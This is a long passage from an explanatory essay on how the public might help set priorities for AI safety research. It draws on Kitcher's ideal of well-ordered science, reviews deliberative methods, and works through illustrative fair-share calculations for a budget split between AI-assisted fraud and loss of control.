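# Democratic Agenda-Setting for AI Safety Research

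## The choice among AI risks to study

Democratic agenda-setting for AI safety research is the idea that informed members of the public should help decide which AI risks researchers study and how much money each gets. Its philosophical starting point is Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", in which research pursues the problems that people representing all human points of view would endorse in an ideal, informed conversation.

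AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some philosophers and computer scientists work on theoretical questions, such as whether a very capable system would have reasons to seek power. Most of the technical work is experimental. Researchers test whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, study how a model's internal workings turn an input into an output (called interpretability), and look for ways people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Others study how outsiders might audit AI companies, or what rules governments might set. Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and AI companies all employ safety researchers.

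A field's research agenda is the list of questions it works on and the share of money and people each question gets. The shares matter as much as the list, because a risk can appear in every survey of the field while almost nobody works on it.

### Five risks that compete for money

The fullest recent survey of AI risks is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, using evidence from before December 2025. Five of the risks it describes show how much the candidates for research funding differ from one another.

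- Criminals and propagandists use AI to clone voices, forge images and write persuasive text, in order to take people's money or change their opinions.
- People who rely on AI tools may lose skills of their own, or stop checking the answers they get.
- Automation may cost some workers their jobs or push down their wages.
- AI systems may help someone with little training to make a biological weapon, by explaining the science and correcting mistakes in the laboratory.
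- AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it, and some experts think that this could end in human extinction.

Any list of this kind reflects a decision about what to leave out. The 2025 edition of the same assessment also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. This was reasonable because scientific understanding is thinnest at the frontier, so a careful review is most useful there. But a reader who treated the 2026 edition as a complete list of AI safety concerns would miss algorithmic bias.

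The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that where the field draws its boundary affects which priorities and perspectives it admits. The boundary influences what researchers read, whom they work with, which work they take seriously, and whom officials turn to for expert advice. They compare three definitions of the field. On the "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy or economic harm and the people who know about it. The "Engineering Conception" admits projects that use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. It excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power,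 as well as proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception. They argue that so wide a field would not neglect catastrophe but only stop giving it automatic priority. Work on catastrophic risk would still rank first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. This seems right, but it relies on a ranking that nobody has. Judging that a project against voice-cloning fraud reduces more harm than a project against loss of control requires weighing many moderate losses against an unknown chance of an enormous one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark that safety research largely takes it for granted that a given outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Widening the field adds more risks to the comparison but does not provide a way to make it.

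### Which risks, which methods, which rules

People who argue about AI often conflate three decisions: which risks to study, how to study them, and what to regulate or build. A funder that moves money from research on overreliance to research on biological weapons, for example, has decided which risk to study.

Researchers then have to decide how to study the risk. They might run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with, say, only the internet. Real weapons work could break national law or international treaties, so researchers often substitute a harmless task such as growing low-risk bacteria. They might instead test the model on virology, or remove material about pathogens from its training data.

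A separate question is whether DNA synthesis companies should have to screen their orders, or whether developers should restrict access to protein-design software. Research informs those decisions, but legislators and developers make them, and they have to weigh both the medical benefits and the danger.

Democratic agenda-setting concerns the choice of which AI risks to study. Limiting it to this choice makes it easier for lay people to take part, since they can think that fraud gets too little attention without having a view on how to design uplift studies.

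But the three decisions affect one another. What a government can sensibly regulate depends partly on what people chose to study some years earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations of chemical risk have had less attention than evaluations of biological risk, so an official with a question about nerve agents will probably find less research to consult.

Dividing a budget by risk is also complicated because much technical work bears on several risks at once. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they were trained on, and that interpretability has no special connection with catastrophe. Money for interpretability therefore has no obvious place in a budget with one line for fraud and another for biological weapons. A funder who asked the public to divide money among risks would have to explain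 how such work would be funded.

### Facts and values in the same choice

Choosing which AI risks to study requires both factual estimates and value judgements. The factual estimates cover how likely a harm is and how tractable the problem is, meaning how much progress a given amount of research is likely to make. The value judgements concern how bad the harm would be, whose suffering counts for how much, and how much risk is acceptable.

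The evidence on likelihood varies widely between risks. AI-assisted fraud is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues find no reliable statistics on its extent, partly because victims and institutions are too embarrassed to report it. They also cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. This estimate measures exposure to AI rather than unemployment, and economists disagree about whether new work will replace the jobs lost.

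The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory protocols. But some experts argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials, and to carry out the procedures.

Experts disagree most sharply about loss of control. Some call it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. More data on present systems will not resolve all of these differences.

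People need specialist knowledge to assess the likelihood or mechanism of risks like biological weapons and loss of control, but much less of it to assess voice-cloning fraud. Perhaps the hardest question for democratic agenda-setting is whether a briefing can give lay people enough of that knowledge.

Even if specialists agreed on the probability of every risk, they would still have to judge how much each one matters before they could set a research agenda. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. How much this matters depends partly on how often doctors will have to manage without the tool, which is a factual question, and partly on how much one values human skill that a machine could replace. Risks also differ in who bears the harm, and no measurement shows how to rank them on that basis. In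 a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent, and sexual deepfakes affect women disproportionately. Early signs of falling demand for labour appear among people starting their careers in occupations exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have so far kept their jobs. On the worst account, a loss of control over AI would harm everybody.

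Bengio and colleagues raise the question of how much risk companies should accept when they release new models. Companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policy and habit, and there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Funders face the same question earlier, when they set the research budget, because leaving a risk unstudied means accepting it without finding out how large it is.

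The two sides are not always easy to separate. Researchers who want to count cases of AI manipulation must first define manipulation, and they disagree about how to tell it from legitimate persuasion. A figure for how common it is may look like a plain fact, but it depends on where they drew that line.

### Who might choose, and how the public might take part

In expert-driven agenda-setting, specialists choose the priorities by agreeing on a common text, answering a survey or reviewing one another's proposals. They know the evidence best, but expertise in one risk does not extend to all of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument also implies that someone has already decided which specialists to ask.

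In funder-driven agenda-setting, the foundation, government body or company that pays for the research chooses which risks to study. AI companies are an unusual case because they also build the systems being studied. They have information about their models that outsiders lack, which is a reason to involve them, but they also face competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety work, so there is reason not to let them make the choice alone.

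The remaining candidate for choosing which AI risks to study is the public. The case for letting it choose rests more on its exposure to the harms than on its knowledge, and depends heavily on how people are asked.

An opinion poll asks a sample of the population prepared questions, usually with a fixed set of answers, and records what people think at that moment. Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* criticizes such polls for capturing "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". Stanford has an interest in making this criticism because it is home to a competing method, but fixed answers are also a limitation. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. When given five answers, almost everyone chose one of them, but when the question was open, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not among the five.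 A poll with a fixed list of AI risks would likewise miss any risk that is not on the list.

Salganik and Levy proposed the wiki survey, in which respondents choose between two statements at a time, for as many pairs as they like, and may add statements for later respondents to vote on. Each statement gets a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another statement picked at random. When the New York City Mayor's Office asked residents for ideas for a greener city, it began with 25 ideas, and 1,436 respondents added 464 more. Choosing between pairs suits questions about budgets because respondents cannot rate everything as equally important. But the method does not by itself teach respondents about the issues, and New York recruited through public meetings and social media, so its respondents may not have been representative of the city.

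Two other forms also teach participants about the topic. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to question experts and talk in small groups. The organisers then survey them again to see how their opinions have changed. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose lay people by lot to mirror the population. These members hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations they have written together.

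In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Česnulaitytė reports that deliberative polls commissioned by public authorities averaged 226 participants and 1.6 days. Citizens' assemblies averaged 90 participants and 18.8 days, though this is based on only six cases. Česnulaitytė considers the deliberative poll better at showing how opinion changes than at producing detailed recommendations. A funder could use a poll to learn whether people care more about losing control of AI after hearing the arguments, but an assembly looks more suitable for producing a reasoned division of a budget.

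In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the OECD recommends deliberative processes for dilemmas about values, complex problems with trade-offs and long-term issues. The choice among AI risks fits that description well enough, but time is a practical difficulty. The assemblies Česnulaitytė describes took an average of 47 weeks from first meeting to last, and Bengio and colleagues note that early uplift studies went out of date quickly as models improved. The technical part of an assembly's briefing could also go out of date before the members voted, though their view of how losing a job compares with having a pension stolen would probably stay relevant for longer.

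## Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science

A funder who put the same budget question to an opinion poll, a wiki survey and a citizens' assembly would probably get three different answers, and would need a standard for choosing among them. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher proposed one in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), mainly in the chapters *Organizing Inquiry* and *Well-Ordered Science*, and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). He wrote about science in general and took many of his examples from biology and medicine.

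### Why truth is not enough

Kitcher points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid false beliefs could do so by believing nothing. Scientists risk error because they want to learn significant truths. He holds that no general measure identifies these truths, and that their significance depends on what people need and what they are curious about.

He illustrates the difficulty with a search for his family's dog, which got out when a meter reader left the gate open. The four people looking for it had a better chance of finding it if they split up than if they all searched the most likely route, and they could see this because they all wanted the same thing. Chemists trying to work out the structure of one important molecule are in much the same position, and the wish to win a prize may be enough to spread them sensibly between two methods. But science as a whole has no single goal, so someone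 has to say what researchers ought to be trying to achieve before anyone can ask whether they have divided up the work well.

One way to do this would be to list the things that are good for people regardless of what they want, such as liberty and the chance to develop their talents, then add up how much of them each person gets over a lifetime and subtract something for inequality. Kitcher calls this objectivism and does not see how to make it work. He cannot separate what is good for a person from what that person would want on reflection, and he finds it extremely difficult to combine different people's welfare into one total. So he starts from people's own preferences and limits the account to societies that already honour democratic ideals. He presents the result as one of a family of possible answers and does not expect to have got the details right.

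Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, gives values a larger part than his earlier book did. According to Brown's review, in the earlier book scientists could work out which questions were significant from their practical usefulness and from natural curiosity, and moral and political values came in only afterwards. In the later book, a problem counts as significant because an ideal conversation that includes all the relevant values would single it out. On this view, scientists who call a question important are making a claim that other people are entitled to dispute.

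### Vulgar democracy and elitism

The simplest way to make research serve what people want is to fund a project whenever a majority would vote for it. Kitcher calls this vulgar democracy. It does not require an actual vote, since a committee could fund the same projects by reliably predicting the result. Kitcher objects that people often form their preferences on impulse or in ignorance. He predicts a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which basic research loses out, short-term benefits dominate, and funding goes to a few fashionable topics.

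Elitism is the other extreme. Jamieson (2002), in *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's first book on the subject, defines it as the view that science policy should follow the preferences of those who know best, whether scientists or the people who pay them. Gaillard (2013), in *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate*, compares it to an old-fashioned doctor prescribing treatment without regard to the patient's consent. Its popularity is hard to gauge. The European Commission reported in 2010 that Europeans would rather leave decisions about science to scientists, but Gaillard adds up the answers in the same survey and finds 51% in favour of public involvement and 43% against. According to Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Kitcher objects that scientists and a privileged group of funders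 currently set priorities together and tend to neglect everybody else's interests.

Jamieson calls this way of arguing a "Goldilocks strategy". Kitcher rejects two extreme positions and offers an apparently moderate alternative, so he never has to answer the most plausible version of either extreme. The objection has some merit. A sensible elitist might let scientists control the budget but exclude those with a financial stake and require the rest to publish their reasons. A sensible populist might let people vote only after a briefing. Kitcher's arguments against the extremes do not refute either proposal.

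However, the complaint matters less than it first seems to, because Kitcher's ideal is a test for institutions, and either of these schemes might pass it. The complaint is more serious when Jamieson turns to the many positions between the extremes. He cannot tell exactly which of them Kitcher holds, or why Kitcher prefers it to similar ones.

### The conversation, step by step

Kitcher illustrates well-ordered science with a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. They make suggestions, explain what they like and how much, learn about options they had not considered, and drop anything that one of them finds too unattractive. The plan they end up with may differ from the one that would have won a vote at the start. In well-ordered science, the family is replaced by ideal deliberators, imagined people who together represent all the viewpoints in a society.

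Kitcher's ideal covers three decisions: which projects get resources, what researchers may not do in pursuing them, and how to apply the results. The first decision sets the research agenda, and Kitcher's 2001 procedure for making it has six steps.

1. Scientists teach the deliberators what each line of research could achieve and why it might matter. They use "significance graphs", which Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, describes as structures that illustrate how and which questions are significant. Each deliberator then lists the outcomes that they would like research to bring about, and says how strongly they want each one. Kitcher calls these tutored preferences, and they change again at the next step.
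2. The deliberators compare lists and explain their reasons. They respect one another's preferences and look for a list that leaves nobody substantially underrepresented. Each of them revises their own list to take account of what the others need.
3. They settle on a collective list. If they do not all favour the same one, each says which lists they could accept as fair. If exactly one list is acceptable to everybody, they adopt it. If several are, they vote among those, and if none is, they vote on every list that anyone has accepted.
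4. Experts estimate the chance that each project would deliver the outcomes on the list. The deliberators find these experts by following a chain of deference, from scientists in general to a field, and from the field to a subfield. Kitcher disqualifies anyone with a personal stake in the project.
5. A disinterested arbitrator takes each possible size of budget and finds the division of the money that has the highest expected utility, leaving out any division that would break the moral limits on research.
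6. The deliberators choose the size of the budget and the agenda that goes with it, by majority vote if they cannot agree.

Expected utility here means the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose the deliberators assign a value of 10 to a cure for a disease and 4 to a better account of how stars form, and the same money would buy either a 20% chance of the cure or a 70% chance of the account. The cure has an expected utility of 2 and the account 2.8, so the arbitrator funds the astronomers, even though everybody cares more about the disease. The calculation takes tractability from the experts' probabilities and people's preferences from the deliberators' list.

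The calculation needs definite probabilities, which experts often cannot supply. When experts give only a range or disagree, or when people dispute who the experts are, Kitcher keeps all the estimates and records how much support each group of experts has among deliberators who know its past performance. The arbitrator then follows the majority view among the people whom the deliberators most often regard as experts. Kitcher does not specify how the arbitrator does this, saying only that it is what reasonable people do when experts differ. This is the least developed part of the procedure, and the result would depend heavily on it for a disputed risk such as loss of control over AI.

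The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Kitcher therefore accepts that his voting rules could give strange results, but he hopes they would do so only in far-fetched situations.

The 2011 version is simpler. *Well-Ordered Philosophy?* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013) describes deliberators who learn about the state of research, say what they want, and modify this in light of what others want. They then assess the consequences with the help of experts before trying to reach a consensus. If the experts disagree, the deliberators hear all the forecasts, the grounds for each, and the record of the people making it. Experts have no special standing on what is worth wanting because, Brown reports, Kitcher holds that nobody is an expert on value judgements.

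### Who takes part, and in what spirit

The two books differ on whom the deliberators represent. In the 2001 book, they represent only the citizens of the society that pays for the research. Kitcher saw that a rich country that decides to work on diabetes may be giving up work on malaria, so he required the deliberators to learn what foreigners and future generations need, but he gave neither group a vote. He rejected a conversation among all of humanity because he thought people who did not share democratic ideals might never understand one another. If they were taught to, he thought, they might no longer be able to speak for the people they represented.

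By 2011 Kitcher had changed his mind, and the ideal conversation now included every perspective in the human population, "including those of people yet unborn" (quoted from his book in Larroulet Philippi 2019, *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*). The change came from a theory of ethics he had developed in the meantime. Brown explains that Kitcher regards ethics as a kind of social technology, which prehistoric groups worked out through discussion among equals to deal with failures of altruism. The ideal conversation is a perfected form of those discussions, extended to all of humanity and to future generations.

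This addresses the malaria example, because people with the disease now have a say. But it is hard to see how it removes the earlier worry that people could be taught until they no longer represent anyone. There is also no way to ask people who are not yet born what they want.

In the later book, Kitcher also requires more goodwill from the deliberators. In 2001 he had them respect one another's preferences, whereas in 2011 he requires what he calls mutual engagement, in which they are "dedicated to promoting the wishes other participants eventually form". Jung and colleagues take this to rule out sacrificing a minority's interests to the majority's.

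### A standard that nobody has to act out

Kitcher defines science as perfectly well-ordered if its institutions, however they work, invariably lead to the research that the ideal deliberators would have chosen. He thinks that actually holding such a discussion across a whole population would quite probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because dealings among real people are imperfect and costly. In 2011 he went further and called any actual conversation of this kind impossible.

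Kitcher's standard would favour a committee of experts over a citizens' assembly if the committee came closer to the ideal result. Brown remarks that Kitcher seems happy to accept elitism on those terms, but thinks John Dewey, the American pragmatist whose account of democracy Kitcher largely follows, would have preferred real public engagement even if it led further from the ideal result. A supporter of assemblies therefore has to show either that they come closer to the ideal result than the alternatives do, or that taking part has a value of its own, which Kitcher's standard leaves out.

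Kitcher uses the standard mainly to look for faults in how societies now set research agendas. One such fault is the systematic neglect of some group's interests. Politicians will not necessarily correct it, because a minority spread thinly across many electoral districts may not be worth courting in any of them.

Early neglect can also perpetuate itself. To show how, Kitcher supposes that before the contraceptive pill existed, men would have preferred a pill for women and women a pill for men. Researchers developed the female pill first. Even if both kinds later received equal funding, the male pill would be more expensive and have worse side effects, so women who would have preferred it if the two were otherwise equal would keep choosing the female one. Kitcher calls this the "Nonrepresentational Ratchet". He does not claim that history went this way, but the mechanism is plausible for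 any field in which early research makes some later research cheaper.

Even a roughly right agenda can be presented to the public on the wrong grounds. Champions of the project to sequence the human genome told Congress that it would lead to medical breakthroughs. Most of the scientists had what Kitcher considers a better reason. They expected sequencing, especially of selected nonhuman organisms, to transform the study of physiology and development in time. Well-informed citizens might have been glad to pay for that. But the public expected cures, and this pressured researchers to produce quick results. It also drew attention away from what the project would deliver first, many genetic tests that would reveal risks people could do little about and might expose them to discrimination. Kitcher calls this the problem of false consciousness. An AI safety programme that won public money by promising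 more than it could deliver would have the same problem, however good its research.

### Whether the ideal has any authority

Kitcher expects well-ordered science to treat the worst-off people decently, but Jamieson doubts that the procedure guarantees this. He imagines a policy that would bring enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who would lose so little that they would hardly notice. He knows of no argument, short of assuming the conclusion, that would stop the ideal deliberators from adopting it. He also doesn't see what would stop them from giving up particle physics in favour of research on ageing. Someone who judges an agenda by the process behind it has to accept whatever that process produces, and Jamieson suspects Kitcher of assuming that it would produce only outcomes he likes.

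Kitcher later added mutual engagement, which makes Jamieson's policy less likely, since people devoted to one another's wishes would be reluctant to harm the poorest even slightly. But it does this by stipulating that the deliberators care about the poorest, which is close to what Jamieson was complaining about.

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, asks why an imaginary democratic decision should have any authority over research. He agrees that philosophers need some standard for judging research agendas. Kitcher's original reason for choosing a democratic standard was that his readers already take democracy for granted. Keren replies that everybody values truth as well, yet Kitcher's own book denies that truth by itself can be the goal of science. So the fact that everybody values democracy does not show that a democratic procedure should set the goals of science either.

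Keren then considers whether the usual arguments for democracy support a decision that nobody actually makes. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves people's characters, but people can't take part in a conversation that never happens. Other philosophers argue that democracies tend to choose better policies. An imagined vote could meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But people are bad at predicting what such a vote would decide, so imagining it is little help. Keren adds that if officials could get the benefits of democracy just by thinking about hypothetical votes, that would be a powerful argument against holding real ones.

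The value of self-government does not support the ideal either, since people do not govern themselves through decisions they never made. Keren thinks equality is the most promising basis for the ideal, but that it fails too. If everyone has an equal right to property, people may spend their own money on whatever research they like, regardless of how a vote would turn out. A utilitarian would sometimes give scientists a greater say than other people, because the choice of what to investigate affects scientists most when the knowledge has no practical use. And a principle that requires a fair distribution of goods can conflict with the result of a vote, which depends on what the voters happen to want. Kitcher's later theory of ethics does not solve the problem, because even if an ideal conversation settles which moral principles are true, one of those principles might give the choice of research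 agenda to someone else.

Keren himself says that the argument about scientists' lives applies only to knowledge that people value for its own sake. It therefore has little bearing on research meant to prevent harm, in which the whole population has a stake. The argument from property fits a private foundation much better than a government.

The point about moral principles is harder to answer. Kitcher could reply that ideal deliberators who accepted a principle would choose the agenda it favours, so no conflict could arise. But this reply works only if they all accept the same principle, and Kitcher expects them sometimes to disagree and vote.

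Keren still thinks the imagined conversation is useful as a warning. If ideal deliberators would reject an agenda, something may have gone wrong with the institutions that set it. Similarly, someone who finds that ideal deliberators would reject their priorities has reason to ask whose interests they have overlooked.

### Whether the ideal can guide anyone

Other critics object that the ideal is too far removed from real conditions to help with real decisions. The philosopher Helen Longino made this objection in *Science and the Common Good* (2002), as did Heather Douglas in a 2013 review of Kitcher's later book. Larroulet Philippi associates Longino with a general doubt about whether a theory built for ideal circumstances is relevant in others. Douglas also questions how much hypothetical consent is worth. People have not agreed to a research budget just because they would have agreed to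 it had they been better informed and more generous. Irzık and Kurtulmus also credit her with the point that nobody knows what the ideal deliberators would decide, so their decisions cannot be a basis for sound recommendations. In *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* (2015), Fernández Pinto argues that the ideal is a poor guide to commercialised research in particular.

Kitcher replies that these critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it. The ideal is the goal, and finding institutions that would achieve it is a separate task. Without some idea of their goal, he says, people's efforts to improve things will be "leaps in the dark". He accepts that an ideal is worth having only if one can envisage a path towards it, and argues that medical research shows his ideal meets this condition. He claims that ideal deliberators would divide research effort among diseases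 according to the suffering each one causes, setting aside differences in tractability, and that the present division is nothing like this. Larroulet Philippi denies that anyone could know even this much about what ideal deliberators would choose.

Larroulet Philippi also draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who questions in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) whether people need a picture of perfection. They can tell that reducing gender discrimination is an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Even if they did know, they would still need a way to judge how far short of it each imperfect arrangement falls.

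Sen seems right about this, but his example is an easy one because few people think that ending discrimination destroys anything of value. Moving money from one line of research to another nearly always means that somebody loses something, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the move was an improvement. Comparing research agendas therefore requires some standard, though it can be much less than a description of perfect science. Kitcher's own diagnoses need only a partial standard, since an observer can notice that an agenda ignores a group's interests, or was funded because of false promises, without knowing what the best agenda would be.

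### Trying it with real people

Kitcher's later book contains some practical proposals, which Irzık and Kurtulmus say his critics have mostly ignored. He favours a form of deliberative polling, a method James Fishkin developed. A representative group of citizens would hear scientists explain a consensus and the evidence behind it, followed by challenges to it and the scientists' answers. The citizens would keep asking questions until they had resolved their doubts, then explain what they had learned to the wider public.

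Kitcher made this proposal to restore trust in scientific findings, such as those on climate change and evolution, so it concerns what people should believe more than what researchers should study. But setting a research agenda depends on the same kind of teaching, which will not work if the citizens distrust the teachers.

Irzık and Kurtulmus think the proposal requires too much of the citizens and too little of the scientists. Lay people may well be unable to learn enough climatology in a few days or weeks to judge the evidence, and they could not pass that understanding on to a whole population. They are better placed to judge whether the researchers have the right qualifications and the respect of their peers, whether they have conflicts of interest or a record of misconduct, and whether they respond to criticism. Irzık and Kurtulmus also think the scientists should expect to learn from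 the citizens, because one-way teaching "smacks of indoctrination" and lay people sometimes know things that the experts do not.

The advice to choose teachers without conflicts of interest is sound, but hard to follow when the subject is a research budget. Most people who can explain a field well work in it, and would gain if the citizens gave it more money. Kitcher noticed this problem in 2001 but set it aside because an ideal can assume ideal experts, who know everything real experts know and have nothing at stake. Organisers of an actual briefing have to use real experts, but they could at least invite researchers from competing fields, who would each have a reason to point out what the others exaggerate.

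People also look for more than honesty and competence in an expert. Irzık and Kurtulmus say that someone has basic trust in scientists when they have good reason to think the scientists are honestly reporting reliable research. Enhanced trust also requires that, where public welfare is at stake, the scientists weigh possible mistakes as the public would. They compare this with investment advice. A qualified adviser who enjoys risk is worth listening to, but a cautious investor has more reason to follow a qualified adviser who is cautious too.

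Even honest experts may fail to earn enhanced trust. Irzık and Kurtulmus discuss the now discredited claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They suspect, though without data, that scientists were thinking mainly of the danger to the population if fewer people were vaccinated, while parents were thinking of their own child, whom other families' vaccinations would partly protect anyway. Parents could then believe that the scientists were honest and competent but disagree with them about whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim would be worse.

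They propose recruiting scientists and teachers from many social groups, so that people have some reason to expect experts to share their values. They cite a study in which African American patients were more likely to act on medical advice from African American doctors, especially if they distrusted the medical system. This evidence is only suggestive, because advice about one's own health differs from a briefing on research priorities.

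Gaillard compares Kitcher's procedure with a public debate on nanotechnology held in France in 2009 and 2010 at the government's request. The National Commission for Public Debate, which ran it, prepared a large information file with help from scientific experts and a focus group of 15 lay people. Research organisations, environmental groups, trade unions and others contributed 51 statements of their own. In design, this was fairly close to the teaching stage of Kitcher's procedure, but the debate missed its targets for attendance and website visits.

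The meetings were open to everyone, and opponents of the debate shouted and unfurled banners, forcing several meetings to be cancelled. They argued that taking part would lend legitimacy to a decision in favour of nanotechnology that the authorities had already made. There was some evidence for this. Funding agencies were inviting research proposals on nanotechnology while the debate was being prepared, and the government, which was supposed to announce its decisions as soon as the debate ended, said nothing for two years. The environment ministry, not the authorities in charge of research, finally issued a statement in February 2012.

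The French debate also limited the public to the field the government had picked, whereas Kitcher's ideal deliberators compare all lines of research. Even within that field, the discussion focused on risks and regulation, with little about which research to pursue. Gaillard suggests making one institution responsible for both the public discussion and the choice of research programmes, and making such discussions a faster and more routine part of government.

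Gaillard does not think any real procedure can fully meet Kitcher's three conditions of representation, information and mutual engagement. Bringing a fully representative group up to a high level of knowledge could take for ever. People who are already well informed tend to have strong interests in the field and are unlikely to change their minds. Organisers have to decide which condition matters most to them, and Gaillard warns against always choosing information, because officials who insist that citizens must first be properly educated can put off the debate indefinitely. Gaillard argues that the conversation is worth having once people reach a reasonable threshold of knowledge, and leaves organisers to set that threshold.

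## The ideal applied to a budget for AI risks

Kitcher uses medical research to show how his ideal can guide decisions. Governments and companies in rich countries pay for most health research, and they spend little of the money on diseases of the poor. The Global Forum for Health Research, founded to correct this imbalance, called it the "10/90 gap". *The 10/90 Gap*, a letter Jupp wrote for the Forum, puts annual spending at US$73 billion, with less than 10% of it going to 90% of the world's health problems. Spending rose from $30 billion in 1990 to almost $106 billion in 2001, but according to White's *Global spending on health research still skewed towards wealthy nations*, high-income countries still did most of the research, and did it for themselves.

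### The fair-share principle

Flory and Kitcher (2004), in *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda*, compared the share of research money that goes to malaria and tuberculosis with the share of deaths they cause, and concluded that both get too little. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, give figures for 2001 in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Malaria accounted for 46 million DALYs and received $288 million for research, or about $6 per DALY. Diabetes accounted for 16 million and received $1.65 billion, or about $102 per DALY. Profit explains much of the difference. A new drug cost about $800 million to develop, by a widely cited estimate, and companies ignore a disease if its patients together could not pay that much.

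Reiss and Kitcher propose that research should meet the fair-share principle. If two diseases are about equally tractable, funders should divide research money between them in proportion to the suffering each causes. If funders had followed the principle exactly in 2001, malaria would have received about $3.3 billion, nearly twelve times what it got. Reiss and Kitcher regard the principle as a necessary condition of well-ordered science, and they think it stands even if one rejects Kitcher's account of the common good.

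Kitcher warns that applying the principle mechanically would be foolish, because research on the diseases of the rich might turn out to be more promising (quoted in Wang, 2025, *On the unfairness of the “fair-share principle” for health research*). But he does not say how much extra money a disease should get when research on it is more promising.

### A certain loss and a possible catastrophe

Reiss and Kitcher wrote about disease. The application to AI below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

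Applying the ideal to AI risks requires one change to the principle. Reiss and Kitcher count suffering that has already happened, whereas much of the harm from AI lies in the future. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, argues that even medical funders should look ahead, because years pass before research helps a patient. Dementia, for example, caused 3.5% of the world's deaths in 2016, but forecasters expect it to cause 7.1% in 2060. A funder of AI safety research must also account for the chance that some harms may never happen. The obvious measure is the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

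Suppose a funder must divide a budget between two risks. Risk A is AI-assisted fraud, which will certainly cause a loss of 100,000 units over the next ten years. Risk B is a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI, which has probability *p* of happening in the same period and would cause a loss of 1 billion units. A unit is whatever measure of harm the deliberators have agreed on. If the two risks are equally tractable, B's fair share of the budget is its expected loss divided by the combined expected loss from both risks.

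| Probability of B | Expected loss from B | B's share | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

A funder who puts the probability at 1% would spend about 99% of the budget on the catastrophe, and one who puts it at 0.001% would spend about 9%. They could still agree on how bad both risks are and on the principle for dividing the money. Mistakes about fraud matter much less. If fraud were twice as costly as expected, the catastrophe's share would fall from 99% to 98% at the higher probability, and from 9% to 5% at the lower one. The split therefore depends mostly on the disputed probability, which nobody can settle by counting past cases because there are none.

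The result also depends on how the deliberators handle the dispute. Suppose they think 1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right. If they average the two probabilities, they get just over 0.5% and B receives 98% of the money, so the sceptics' estimate makes hardly any difference. If they average the two budgets instead, B receives 54%. Under Kitcher's 2001 procedure, the arbitrator follows the majority of the recognised experts, so B would receive either 99% or 9%, and a few experts changing their minds could move most of the budget.

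The value placed on future lives can matter as much as the probability. Kitcher's later deliberators speak for people who are not yet born, and if the catastrophe killed everybody, they might count the lives those people would have had. It is hard to say whether a life that never begins is a loss to anyone. But if the deliberators decided that it is, and raised B's loss from 1 billion units to 100 billion, B's share at the lowest probability would rise from 9% to 91%.

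Medical funders face a milder form of this problem. Millum points out that they cannot calculate a disease's burden until they decide whose health counts. Tuberculosis causes 0.08% of lost healthy years in high-income countries but nearly 2% worldwide, so its fair share of funding is about 25 times larger for a funder who counts everybody.

### The same budget under rival principles

Ideal deliberators might not choose the fair-share principle at all. Larroulet Philippi describes several alternatives that they could reasonably prefer.

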